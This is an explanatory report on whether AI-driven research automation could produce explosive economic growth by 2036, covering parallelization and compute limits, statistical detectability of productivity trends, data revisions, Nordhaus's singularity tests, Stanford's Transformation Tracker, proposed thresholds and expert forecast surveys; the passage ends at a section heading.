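The standard equation implies that with enough researchers, technology can improve at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory, which will not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers join the team. The engineers have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

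Trammell's model adds the methods that researchers use to divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these methods improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds and progress explodes. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising, which would be a trend break rather than explosive growth.

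AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes, but they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts of its timing, because researchers have barely studied how quickly coordination methods improve.

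#### Too little computing power

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, which the basic equation ignores. Chan and colleagues find that if a useful experiment has to be about as large as the models companies are training, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. In that case, more efficient software would not help, because experiments and models would need less computing power in the same proportion, and companies would use the savings to train larger models. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, computing power limits progress much less. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

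#### Cheaper AI that is no smarter

The equation also implies that enough mediocre researchers can match a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, if so, enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

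If the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to explode. If only efficiency improves, companies can run more copies of an AI that still cannot do the remaining tasks, and those tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so each task gets less of it.

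The paper estimates r separately for capability and efficiency, and both values have to be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required doubling. In simulations that vary the inputs across the range of published estimates, both conditions hold 49% of the time. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an explosion. It does suggest that the efficiency estimate is so close to the threshold that modest errors in the data could determine whether the condition holds.

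#### Each round takes time

Ord adds that improvement comes in rounds that each take time. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If no round could take less than six months, speed would remain finite. After ten years, the computers would have doubled in speed 16 times and be about 65,000 times as fast.

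Ord shows that if each round of improvement has a minimum length, technology cannot become infinite by any date, however much each round achieves. Growth can still be faster than exponential, which he considers more likely than a singularity. Software companies now spend three months or more training a new model, though they can also improve an existing one without retraining it from scratch.

Rounds that involve factories are much longer. Kording and Marinescu's figure for large manufacturing projects was 25.6 months, so only four complete rounds fit into ten years. For output to triple by 2036, as Musk's claim about robots requires, each round would have to raise it by about a third. That would be extraordinary but would not require a singularity, and the rounds would have to begin almost immediately. If robots could not build factories until 2033, there would be time for only one round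 before 2036, and it would have to triple output.

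## Why can ordinary trend data not settle the question early?

Growth that ends in an explosion can look ordinary for years. Suppose output per hour grows at this rate:

growth rate = 0.2 ÷ (2036 − year)

In 2026 there are ten years left until 2036, so growth is 0.2 ÷ 10, or 2%. The rate rises as 2036 gets closer and becomes infinite at the start of that year. The formula is an illustration, not a forecast, and nobody has estimated it from data.

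| Start of | Growth rate | Output per hour, compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0% | The same |
| 2028 | 2.5% | 0.5% higher |
| 2030 | 3.3% | 2% higher |
| 2033 | 6.7% | 11% higher |
| 2035 | 20% | 32% higher |

By 2030 output per hour is only about 2% above the steady path. Ordinary ups and downs could easily move it by 3% either way over four years, so economists could not tell the two paths apart from the 2030 data. Output per hour does not double until the last four months of 2035, and it triples about two weeks before the end of that year.

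No real economy could follow the curve that far, because large factories alone take about two years to build. For robots and power stations to triple output by 2036, growth would have to speed up earlier than on the curve, and the data would show it earlier. Growth that followed the formula would therefore be close to the hardest case to detect.

### How many years it takes to see a change

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real change. Suppose economists know the old average growth rate and test whether it has risen by averaging growth over the n years since the suspected change. If one year's growth typically differs from the true average by σ, the n-year average is typically off by σ/√n.

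To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the rise has to be about 2.5 times that error. If δ is the size of the rise, the number of years needed is:

n = (2.5σ/δ)²

A value of 1.5 percentage points for σ fits the official data well. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the yearly changes in output per hour from 1988 to 2024 average 2.0%, with a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. An older official table, *Changes in productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1948-2000*, gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The Economist reports a related sign of noise in the figures, which is that output growth and employment growth have differed by at least two points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

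| Rise in average growth (points a year) | Years of data needed | A rise of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | Goldman Sachs' estimate of AI's effect, cut to a third |
| 0.7 | 29 | From the 2010s to the period since mid-2022 |
| 1.5 | 6 | The internet boom |
| 3 | 2 | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's estimate |
| 10 | 1 | What Musk's claim about robots requires |

The second row shows the current pickup in productivity growth. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), puts growth in US output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. Four years of data are far too few to confirm a change that small. The dispute over whether AI's take-off has begun also rests on too little data. Brynjolfsson compared growth of 2.7% in 2025 with an earlier average of 1.4%, but growth would have to stay at the higher rate for about eight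 years to confirm the change.

Small effects can therefore stay hidden for decades, while very large ones show up almost as soon as they begin. But an effect that becomes large may start small. In the illustration, growth rises so slowly at first that the test would probably not detect the acceleration until 2033, although it started in 2026.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the rise happens all at once and lasts, that economists know the old average exactly, and that each year's noise is independent. In fact, recessions distort several years in a row. Output per hour grew by 4.4% in 2009 and 3.3% in 2010, then fell by 0.2% in 2011. Anyone who had taken the first two years as the start of a lasting rise would have been wrong. Quarterly figures do not help much, because average growth over a period depends only on where output per hour starts and ends.

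With so few years of data, economists can compare industries instead. Syverson found that industries that had adopted AI more widely by 2025 also tended to contribute more to the rise in productivity growth, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakens it most, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry just because it does not fit the pattern.

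### How much the figures change after publication

Early figures are also unreliable. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US output per hour had grown by 0.8% in 1996. Within a year the figure had risen to 1.9%, because a new survey had shown that people worked fewer hours than the Bureau had assumed and statisticians had raised their estimate of output. By 2007 it was 2.7%, as *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) recounts. It has since been revised again, and the slightly narrower series that FRED publishes now shows 2.1%.

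The original figure hid a productivity boom that had already started. The same 1997 release showed average growth of only 0.7% a year over the previous decade, and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projected 1.15% a year for the next one. Four years later it projected 2.7%. In early 1997, a sceptic could have cited official statistics as evidence that computers were doing little for productivity, and an optimist could only have replied, correctly, that the statistics must be wrong.

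This is a good reason not to treat today's figures as proof that AI has had no effect, but the boom that the statistics missed was far smaller than the one Musk predicts.

Productivity estimates can be revised down as well as up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. According to Trading Economics, it then cut the figure to 1.8%, after the estimate of output growth was lowered from 2.6% to 1.5%.

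In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) studied 408 editions of the output-per-hour data, published between 1968 and 2023. The first estimate of a year's growth typically differed from the latest one by about a percentage point, twice the rise in trend growth that takes 56 years to detect.

Better statistics would solve only part of the problem, because most of what economists learn about the trend in a given year comes from seeing what happens afterwards. Goto and his co-authors estimated how much uncertainty about the trend remains as more information arrives. About two-thirds of it was left once all the revisions for a given year were in, and about a quarter was left after another 12 years of data. Their method also tended to spot real shifts a few years late and sometimes found false ones around recessions. In *Learning and Shifts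 in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) similarly concluded that the slowdown of the 1970s and the boom of the 1990s were hard to distinguish from temporary swings at the time.

### What professional forecasters missed

Expert forecasts have a poor record of picking up changes that the data do not yet show. Since the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has used its Survey of Professional Forecasters to ask economists how fast US productivity will grow over the next ten years. N. Kundan Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares their answers with what happened.

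From 1992 to 1998 the middle forecast stayed at 1.5% a year, but growth over the decade after each forecast was 2.1 to 2.7%. The forecasters did not raise their estimate until 2000, about five years into the boom, which is close to the six years in the table above. By 2004, as the boom was ending, they had raised it to 2.5%, and growth over the next ten years was 1.3%. In February 2023, in the first such survey after ChatGPT's release, they lowered their forecast to 1.3%. Growth has been higher since, but the ten-year forecast period does not end until 2033.

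Kishor does not blame the forecasters, since their 1.5% forecast was well above the growth that official figures showed in 1997. Forecasts closely follow recent growth, so they lag when the trend changes.

The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) shows a forecast of 1.8% annual productivity growth over ten years, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.1%, which suggests that the economists expect hours worked to grow more slowly, rather than the economy to grow faster. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel predicted annual GDP growth of 2.1% to 2.4% from 2026 to 2029.

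Given the record, these forecasts are weak evidence against a coming trend break. But the forecasters were off by at most about 1.2 points a year, in either direction. For Musk's prediction to come true, they would have to be off by about ten points, and no past episode shows how well they would forecast a change of that size.

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits don't show up in economic statistics. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and most people pay nothing for chatbots. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, estimate that only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying subscribers in May 2025. AI systems also improve without a change in price, and statisticians find it hard to measure those improvements as extra output.

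Changes in how firms work are even harder to see. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. If statisticians had recorded what industries bought and sold at the time, their tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved from homes into factories.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of chatbots to their users. They offered each survey respondent a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month, and used the answers to estimate how much people would need to be paid to do so. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by the number of users, that gives an annual benefit of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

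The offers were hypothetical, and a minority of enthusiasts account for most of the total. The median user would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month. If everyone valued them that much, the benefit would be about $16 billion a year. But 12% of people turned down even $500, and the researchers did not count any value above that amount, so the true average could be higher.

Either way, the missing benefit is small compared with the economy. The increase between the two surveys was $56 billion, less than 0.2% of US GDP. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) got a similar figure by a different method in *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*. They treated free content as payment in kind to people who watch advertisements or try a free version of a product, and valued it at the cost of providing it. Counting it would have raised US GDP growth by 0.22 percentage points a year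 between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. They warn that the result depends on strong assumptions about prices.

The productivity J-curve could hide more of AI's effect. Syverson, who helped develop the theory, writes that statistics can understate the effect of a new technology for well over a decade, and that the total error can exceed 10%. He concludes that slow measured growth does not show that AI has no effect, even when AI is in wide use.

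This lets each side dismiss the figures it dislikes. If growth is slow, an optimist can say that GDP misses free services or that firms are still investing. If growth is fast, a sceptic can say that part of it is the J-curve's rebound, that pandemic staffing or the business cycle caused it, or that statisticians will soon revise the figure. All of these explanations are reasonable, and several have been right before.

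Measurement errors can explain only a limited gap between true and published growth, though. If statistics understated output per hour by 15% after ten years, measured growth would be about 1.5 points a year too low. Adding 0.2 points for free services brings the gap to less than two points a year. If published growth were 2%, true growth could therefore be nearly 4%, but not 12%.

### What makes a prediction untestable

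The most obvious problem is that the terms are vague. The claim that "money won't matter" leaves open which prices would have to fall and who would stop needing an income, so almost any future with cheaper goods could count as a partial success.

Trend data also cannot settle the question if the forecast date keeps moving. In the formula at the start of this section, growth in 2026 is 2% because the explosion is ten years away. If the date moved back a year every year, the formula would always give 2% growth, and the forecast would always fit the latest data. Musk has moved some of his dates, though by less than that. A forecast with a fixed date can be shown to be wrong. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, and he was wrong.

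A forecast with a firm date can't be tested early unless it also includes predictions for earlier years. If someone predicts only that 2036 will bring abundance, nobody can show they are wrong until 2036, when it will be too late to change plans that relied on the forecast. Accepting the formula commits a forecaster to growth of about 3.3% in 2030 and 6.7% in 2033, which other people can check.

Sceptics often have the same fault. If they expect gradual growth and find another cause for every good year, no result can prove them wrong either. Each side would have to say in advance what result would change its mind. A proponent of the 2036 date might say, for example, that the date is wrong unless US output per hour grows by an average of at least 6% a year from 2028 to 2030, in the figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in early 2031. Naming the edition matters because the figures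 are revised. A rise of four percentage points in annual growth would show clearly in three years of data.

Musk has made one forecast of roughly this kind, double-digit growth by mid-2027. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), tests how informative that forecast would be. It fits a simple statistical model to US GDP since late 2020 to estimate the range in which 99% of future quarters should fall if nothing changes. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside that range. It would be strong evidence of a break from the trend, unless the economy was rebounding from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis. An OpenAI employee's forecast of growth above 5% in 2027 is less useful, because a quarter of 5.1% growth would be within the normal range.

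### Ray Kurzweil's economic forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar prediction a generation earlier in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technology improves at an accelerating rate, so income growth should also accelerate as machines approach and pass human intelligence. FAI lists Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people he influenced.

Kurzweil's 2005 book is hard to check because it contains no growth forecast of his own. It repeats World Bank forecasts for the whole world, which were high largely because China and India were catching up with richer countries. It also doesn't specify whether productivity, GDP or GDP per person is supposed to accelerate.

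Kurzweil had been more specific in a 2001 essay, where he wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI takes this to mean that growth should have been at least 3.5% from about 2002. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic. The essay also predicted that recessions would be "shallow and short lived", but a few years later the US had its worst recession since the 1930s. Kurzweil omitted the paragraph with the growth figure from later versions.

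The economist Arnold Kling, who took these ideas seriously, set a milestone for them about two decades ago. He wrote that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times as high as it was then, growth would have outrun the rising cost of US welfare programmes. By FAI's figures, output per person rose to at most 1.6 times its 2005 level.

In 2024 Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed, but argued that trillions of dollars of output were missing from the statistics. His university paid $3.1 million for a computer in 1963, while a smartphone that is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He put the benefit of social media to Americans at over $1 trillion a year.

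He has a point about what GDP measures, but even $1 trillion is only about 3% of US GDP. Social media took well over a decade to reach that value, so counting it would have added about 0.2 points a year to growth. FAI adds that benefits outside GDP do not produce tax revenue. If AI's abundance came mainly as free services, the government would have no more money for a universal high income than it has now, and people would still have to pay rent.

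Kurzweil's theory also allows for slow periods. As Fisher and Severini explain, he expects each technology to improve quickly and then level off, while the next one takes over and keeps the overall curve rising. A stall in one technology fits the theory, because its successor may be on the way. His growth figure, by contrast, could be checked against data, and the data contradicted it. This counts against his view of how technology affects the economy, but not against his forecasts of AI itself, which may prove much more accurate.

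### Thresholds and quiet periods

Proponents of an abrupt change can reply that slow growth before a threshold doesn't show what happens after it. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, growth stays at an ordinary rate of about 2% a year until machines can do every task, then switches to 18%.

If two theories both predict 2% growth this year, then 2% growth doesn't favor either one. Years of ordinary growth therefore don't support the threshold theory, and all the evidence for it must come from elsewhere, such as what AI can do.

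Once the theory has a date, each year in which the economy does not cross the threshold also counts against it. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of a crossing between 2027 and 2036, with each of the ten years equally likely, and a 50% chance of no crossing. If there has been no crossing by the end of 2031, half of the first 50% is ruled out. The remaining 25% is weighed against the original 50% for no crossing, so the chance of a crossing by 2036 falls to one in three. If there is still none by the end of 2034, it falls to one in six. If the person names no period, the chance never falls, however many years pass without a crossing.

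A threshold theory can also predict what should happen before growth jumps, such as how many tasks machines should have taken over by a given year, and people can check those predictions without waiting for GDP data. Those data could come too late to serve as a warning. A jump in growth from 2% to 18% would be obvious in the first annual figure, but in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse about two years before growth jumps.

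## Which measurements would tell gradual and abrupt change apart?

To give early warning of an abrupt change in growth, a measurement must change before output does, and change differently than it would if growth were going to stay gradual. Economists have proposed more than a dozen candidates, but few meet both conditions.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether explosive growth, which he defined as more than 20% a year, is approaching. He revised the tests in 2017, and the final version appeared in 2021.

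Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Growth explodes only if firms can easily replace labour with information capital, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. In his example, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers stays the same and computers improve by 10% a year. Growth explodes after about 70 years, even though, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, the rate of innovation never changes. Growth speeds up because the fast-improving input makes up a growing share of production, so he looked for signs of that shift as well as for faster growth.

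The table gives the tests in Nordhaus's 2017 version, which used US data up to about 2015.

| Test | Reason for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | Growth explodes only if the elasticity is above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | The model predicts it directly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Income goes to whatever does the producing | Positive |
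| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Better computers count as more capital | Negative, since the ratio had been falling slowly |
| Computers and software are a rising share of all capital | The share should approach 100% | Positive, but software was only 1.6% of private assets in 2012 |
| Productivity is growing fast outside the technology industry | Computer improvements that statisticians miss should show up at the firms that use them | Negative |

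Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% at about the point where capital receives 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and he extended that trend to estimate that it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

That date is sensitive to recent data. The labour share figures for nonfarm businesses imply that capital's share has risen by about 0.8 percentage points a year since early 2020, to 47%. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a date in the late 2060s. A straight line is also poorly suited to the model, in which change speeds up as the economy approaches the threshold. The test is better at showing that the economy is far from the threshold than at predicting when it will get there.

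### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, presents the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 indicators that builds on Nordhaus's list. Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, works on the tracker with Trammell and Connacher Murphy. The lab plans to update the indicators monthly.

| Indicator | Reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
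| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software, as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
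| Software and research, as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

Six indicators are neutral, four show mild evidence of a transformation and two show strong evidence. Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The lab sorts the indicators by a fixed rule. It fits a straight-line trend to each series, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how the series swings around that line. It then simulates many alternative versions of the years after 2019, with swings of the usual size around the trend's 2010 level, and compares them with the average of the latest year's actual data. An average higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence.

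The rule makes the growth indicators hard to trigger. If simulated productivity growth is centred on 2% and varies about as much as the official yearly figures, a year would need growth of about 3.3% to count as mild evidence and 4.5% to count as strong. Growth during the internet boom, at about 3% a year, would have counted as neutral.

#### Why the lab dropped the capital-to-output ratio

The lab left out three of Nordhaus's tests. Two of them, how easily capital replaces labour and how much productivity growth the official accounts miss, are hard to measure promptly. It left out the third, the capital-to-output ratio, because the ratio could rise early in a transformation and fall later, so neither a rise nor a fall would be a clear sign.

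Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise, because computers would pile up faster than output grew. The lab thinks this may happen at first, while firms build data centres that have not yet automated much. But once machines no longer need people to work alongside them, each machine produces more, and the ratio falls. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year. A building boom might raise capital to $400 and output to $110, which lifts the ratio from 3 to 3.6. Full automation might then raise capital to $1,000 and output to $500, for a ratio of 2.

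The 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues show the first half of this path. In the extreme scenario, capital is 56% and output 32% above their no-AI levels, so the capital-output ratio is about 18% higher. Treating a rising ratio as a sign of explosive growth would be right in 2030 but could be wrong a few years later.

### What chance and old trends would produce

Some indicators will pass the cut-offs by luck. If nothing unusual were happening, each would have a 20% chance of reading mild or strong, including a 5% chance of reading strong. Of the 12 indicators, an average of 2.4 would then read mild or strong, including 0.6 strong. Six actually read mild or strong, including two strong.

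The indicators are not independent. Output growth and labour productivity growth usually rise and fall together, electricity is part of energy consumption, and three indicators depend on how much firms spend on computers, software and research. If the 12 indicators were independent, six or more would reach mild or above by chance only about 2% of the time. If they were instead four groups of three, and each group always moved together, the chance would be 18%, which is unremarkable.

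Small changes can also move an indicator across a cut-off. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page, then called the Takeoff Tracker, listed seven indicators as neutral and three as mild. The next month, real interest rates moved from neutral to mild, although the lab did not change its comment on them.

How the lab treats old trends matters more than luck. Because it holds each trend flat after 2010, a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually leave the simulated range. Suppose the cut-off for strong evidence is 2.5 points above the 2010 level. A capital share rising by 0.3 points a year, roughly the pace between 2000 and 2020, would cross it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and would still count as strong evidence today even though its pace had not changed.

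Both of the strong readings come from series that, according to the lab, are continuing their historical upward trends. The lab deliberately counts such trends as evidence because, if automation has been under way for decades, as in Nordhaus's model, an old trend should persist. But persistence cannot show that anything has changed. To separate a long process from a recent break, the lab could rate every indicator twice, once against the flat level and once against the extended trend.

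The capital share might also pass the harder test, because it has risen more than twice as fast since 2020 as in the two decades before. Even if it does, machines might not be the cause. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of the measured rise comes from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs, rather than from productive capital.

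### Supply chains that run without people

The most distinctive indicator in the tracker is the network-adjusted capital share. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its factory and spends $50 on parts. Of that $50, the parts makers and their own suppliers pay $20 in wages and keep $30. Owners of capital receive $60 in total, so the network-adjusted share is 60%.

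If machines did 100% of the work, nobody would earn wages at any stage of production, and machines could make more machines without people. This is what makes growth jump in Korinek and Suh's model. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the literature and finds that automating research alone would speed up such a jump but might not cause it. So a robot factory whose suppliers are also automated would be a more important sign of abrupt change than another rise in the share of AI research that AI does.

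This indicator could also move years before GDP. If a labour-free supply chain produced 0.1% of GDP and doubled in size every year, it would add 0.1 points to growth in the first year and 0.8 points in the fourth, too little to notice among the usual swings in growth. It would add 3.2 points in the sixth year. The chain's network-adjusted share would have been close to 100% from the start.

No such sign has appeared yet. The lab describes the share for electronics as flat or slightly falling, and says the highest share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century.

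The measure can mislead because it counts profits as capital income. If the robot's maker raised the price to $150 and changed nothing else, wages would still be $40, but capital's share would jump to 73% without any new automation. Electronics could produce this kind of false alarm while AI chips are in short supply. Counting the hours people work to build one robot, including hours at suppliers, would avoid the problem because prices don't affect hours.

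### What each kind of model predicts

The table compares weak-link models, feedback models and estimates of modest effects. The participation row is an inference, because the models generally take the number of people who want work as given. The last column shows whether each row's measurement could distinguish the three before output changes.

| Measurement | Weak links | Feedback | Modest effects | Early signal? |
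|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Rises slowly, over decades | Looks ordinary, then passes 10% and keeps rising | 2 to 2.5% a year | No |
| Capital share | Rises, or levels off below 100% | Heads towards 100% | Rises by less than a point by 2030 | Only by its speed |
| Wages | Rise most in work that machines cannot do | Could soar, stall or collapse | About 1% higher by 2030 | Only by the gap between jobs |
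| Participation | Fairly stable, since people are still needed | Falls | Follows ageing and immigration | No |
| Investment in computing | Falls as a share of income once computing is plentiful | Keeps rising, because AI earns the money for more | Drops back when revenue disappoints | Yes, after the first boom |
| Energy use | Rises steadily | Speeds up and stays high | Rises a little, around data centres | Partly |
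| Supply chains without labour | Some human work always remains | Some chains approach 100% capital | No change | Yes |

Capital's share of income is of limited use for telling the two apart, because it rises in models with opposite assumptions. In *Data-Driven Automation*, it approaches 100% whether tasks are easy or hard to substitute for one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that it can settle well below 100%, even when machines do nearly everything, if output is limited by weak links, the essential tasks that are hard to improve. A rising share therefore fits almost any theory unless the rise is very fast.

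Average wages are no better at telling gradual and abrupt change apart. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers end up with almost none of the income, but the economy grows so fast that their pay still eventually rises by 200% a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, wages collapse.

The pay gap between office work and other work is more informative. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI takes over office and professional work but not physical work. By 2030, pay in the other occupations has risen relative to office pay by less than 1% in their modest scenario, 6% in the substantial one and 51% in the extreme one. The gap also depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If office wages hardly adjust, the gap in the extreme scenario is only 18%, but unemployment among office workers reaches 24%, so the pay gap and unemployment have to be considered together.

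Investment changes first, and Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has already climbed sharply, while most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. This boom fits all three columns, because companies invest according to what they expect, and they may be wrong. Part of the extra spending reflects higher memory chip prices, not more computers. The columns differ in what happens next. In a weak-link economy, computing takes a smaller share of income as it gets cheaper, which has been the pattern since the late 1990s.

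*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the feedback can also run through a single AI company, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power, which produces better models. Such a company might accelerate for some time with little effect on GDP, so its accounts would give an earlier signal than national statistics, particularly if they showed that customers, rather than lenders and investors, were paying for the new chips.

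Fast growth would not prove that feedback was causing it, either. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% growth in a weak-link model, with research feedback adding less than 1% to productivity. The growth comes from AI spreading rapidly through office work, so it would fade once little office work was left to automate, unless robots or faster research sustained it.

### Thresholds for 2028, 2030 and 2033

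Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, and they say that none can be ruled out today. The table lists levels for the United States that would count in favour of an abrupt change if the data reached them by the end of each year. These levels are suggestions, not estimates from a model.

| Measurement | Latest | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
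|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, three-year average | 2.1% (one year) | None | 6% | 10% |
| Capital share, nonfarm businesses | 47% | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| Pay in manual and service jobs relative to office jobs, rise since mid-2026 | n/a | 5% | 15% | None |
| Participation, ages 25 to 54, fall since 2026 | n/a | None | 3 points | 10 points |
| Computers' share of business income | 3.0% (data published in 2024) | 4.3% | 6% | 10% |
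| Growth in electricity generation, per year | Slightly above average | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Mild | Strong | 90% |

There is no 2028 threshold for output because two years of data could not distinguish a small acceleration from noise. Capital's share of income would have to rise about twice as fast as it has since 2020 to reach the first two levels, and faster still to reach the third. The 15% threshold for relative pay falls between the values in the substantial and extreme scenarios, even if office wages are slow to adjust. There is no 2033 threshold for relative pay because capable robots would by then be lowering manual workers' pay too. To reach the 2028 threshold for computers, their share of business income would have to return to its late-1990s peak of 4.3%, which should not happen if computing is an ordinary weak-link input.

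The electricity levels are based on the assumption that the economy uses about 2% less electricity per unit of output each year. Growth of 10% would then need about 8% more electricity, while growth of 2.4% would need hardly any extra.

People who use thresholds like these also need to agree in advance on how many must be met. A reasonable rule for 2028 would require the supply-chain threshold and at least two others, counting computing and electricity as one because a data-centre boom would raise both. The supply-chain threshold is essential because an investment boom, a wave of retirements or a rise in profit margins could each raise several of the other figures without machines replacing people throughout production.

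Missing the 2028 thresholds would weaken the case for 2036 without ruling it out, since robotics could still advance suddenly after that. Missing the 2033 thresholds would leave almost no case. If output per hour were still growing at its current rate at the start of 2033, it would then have to grow by about 37% a year to reach three times its current level by 2036.

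## What do forecasts, interest rates and wagers reveal?

It is too early to check the thresholds for 2028 to 2033, so the best available evidence is what informed people expect and what investors and companies do with their money. Investors can lose much more than forecasters if they are wrong.

### What economists expect if AI advances very fast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the questions took eight hours on average to answer. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished, so the sample over-represents people with an unusual interest in the subject.

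The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy under each one, which separates disagreement about AI's progress from disagreement about its economic effects. Economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, at no greater cost.

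| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | Labour force participation in 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year even if AI outperforms people at most tasks two decades earlier. Labor force participation would fall from about 62% to 55%, and AI would cause about half of that decline. Most adults would still have a job or be looking for one.

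Economists were much less sure about this scenario than the medians suggest. The typical economist's 80% range, which should contain the true value four times out of five, ran from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. Combining all the economists' answers gives a one-in-ten chance that growth exceeds 8.4% in this scenario. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance that both happen. Musk's claim about robots requires growth of about 12% a year, and much sooner.

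#### Knowledge of bottlenecks, or anchoring on the past?

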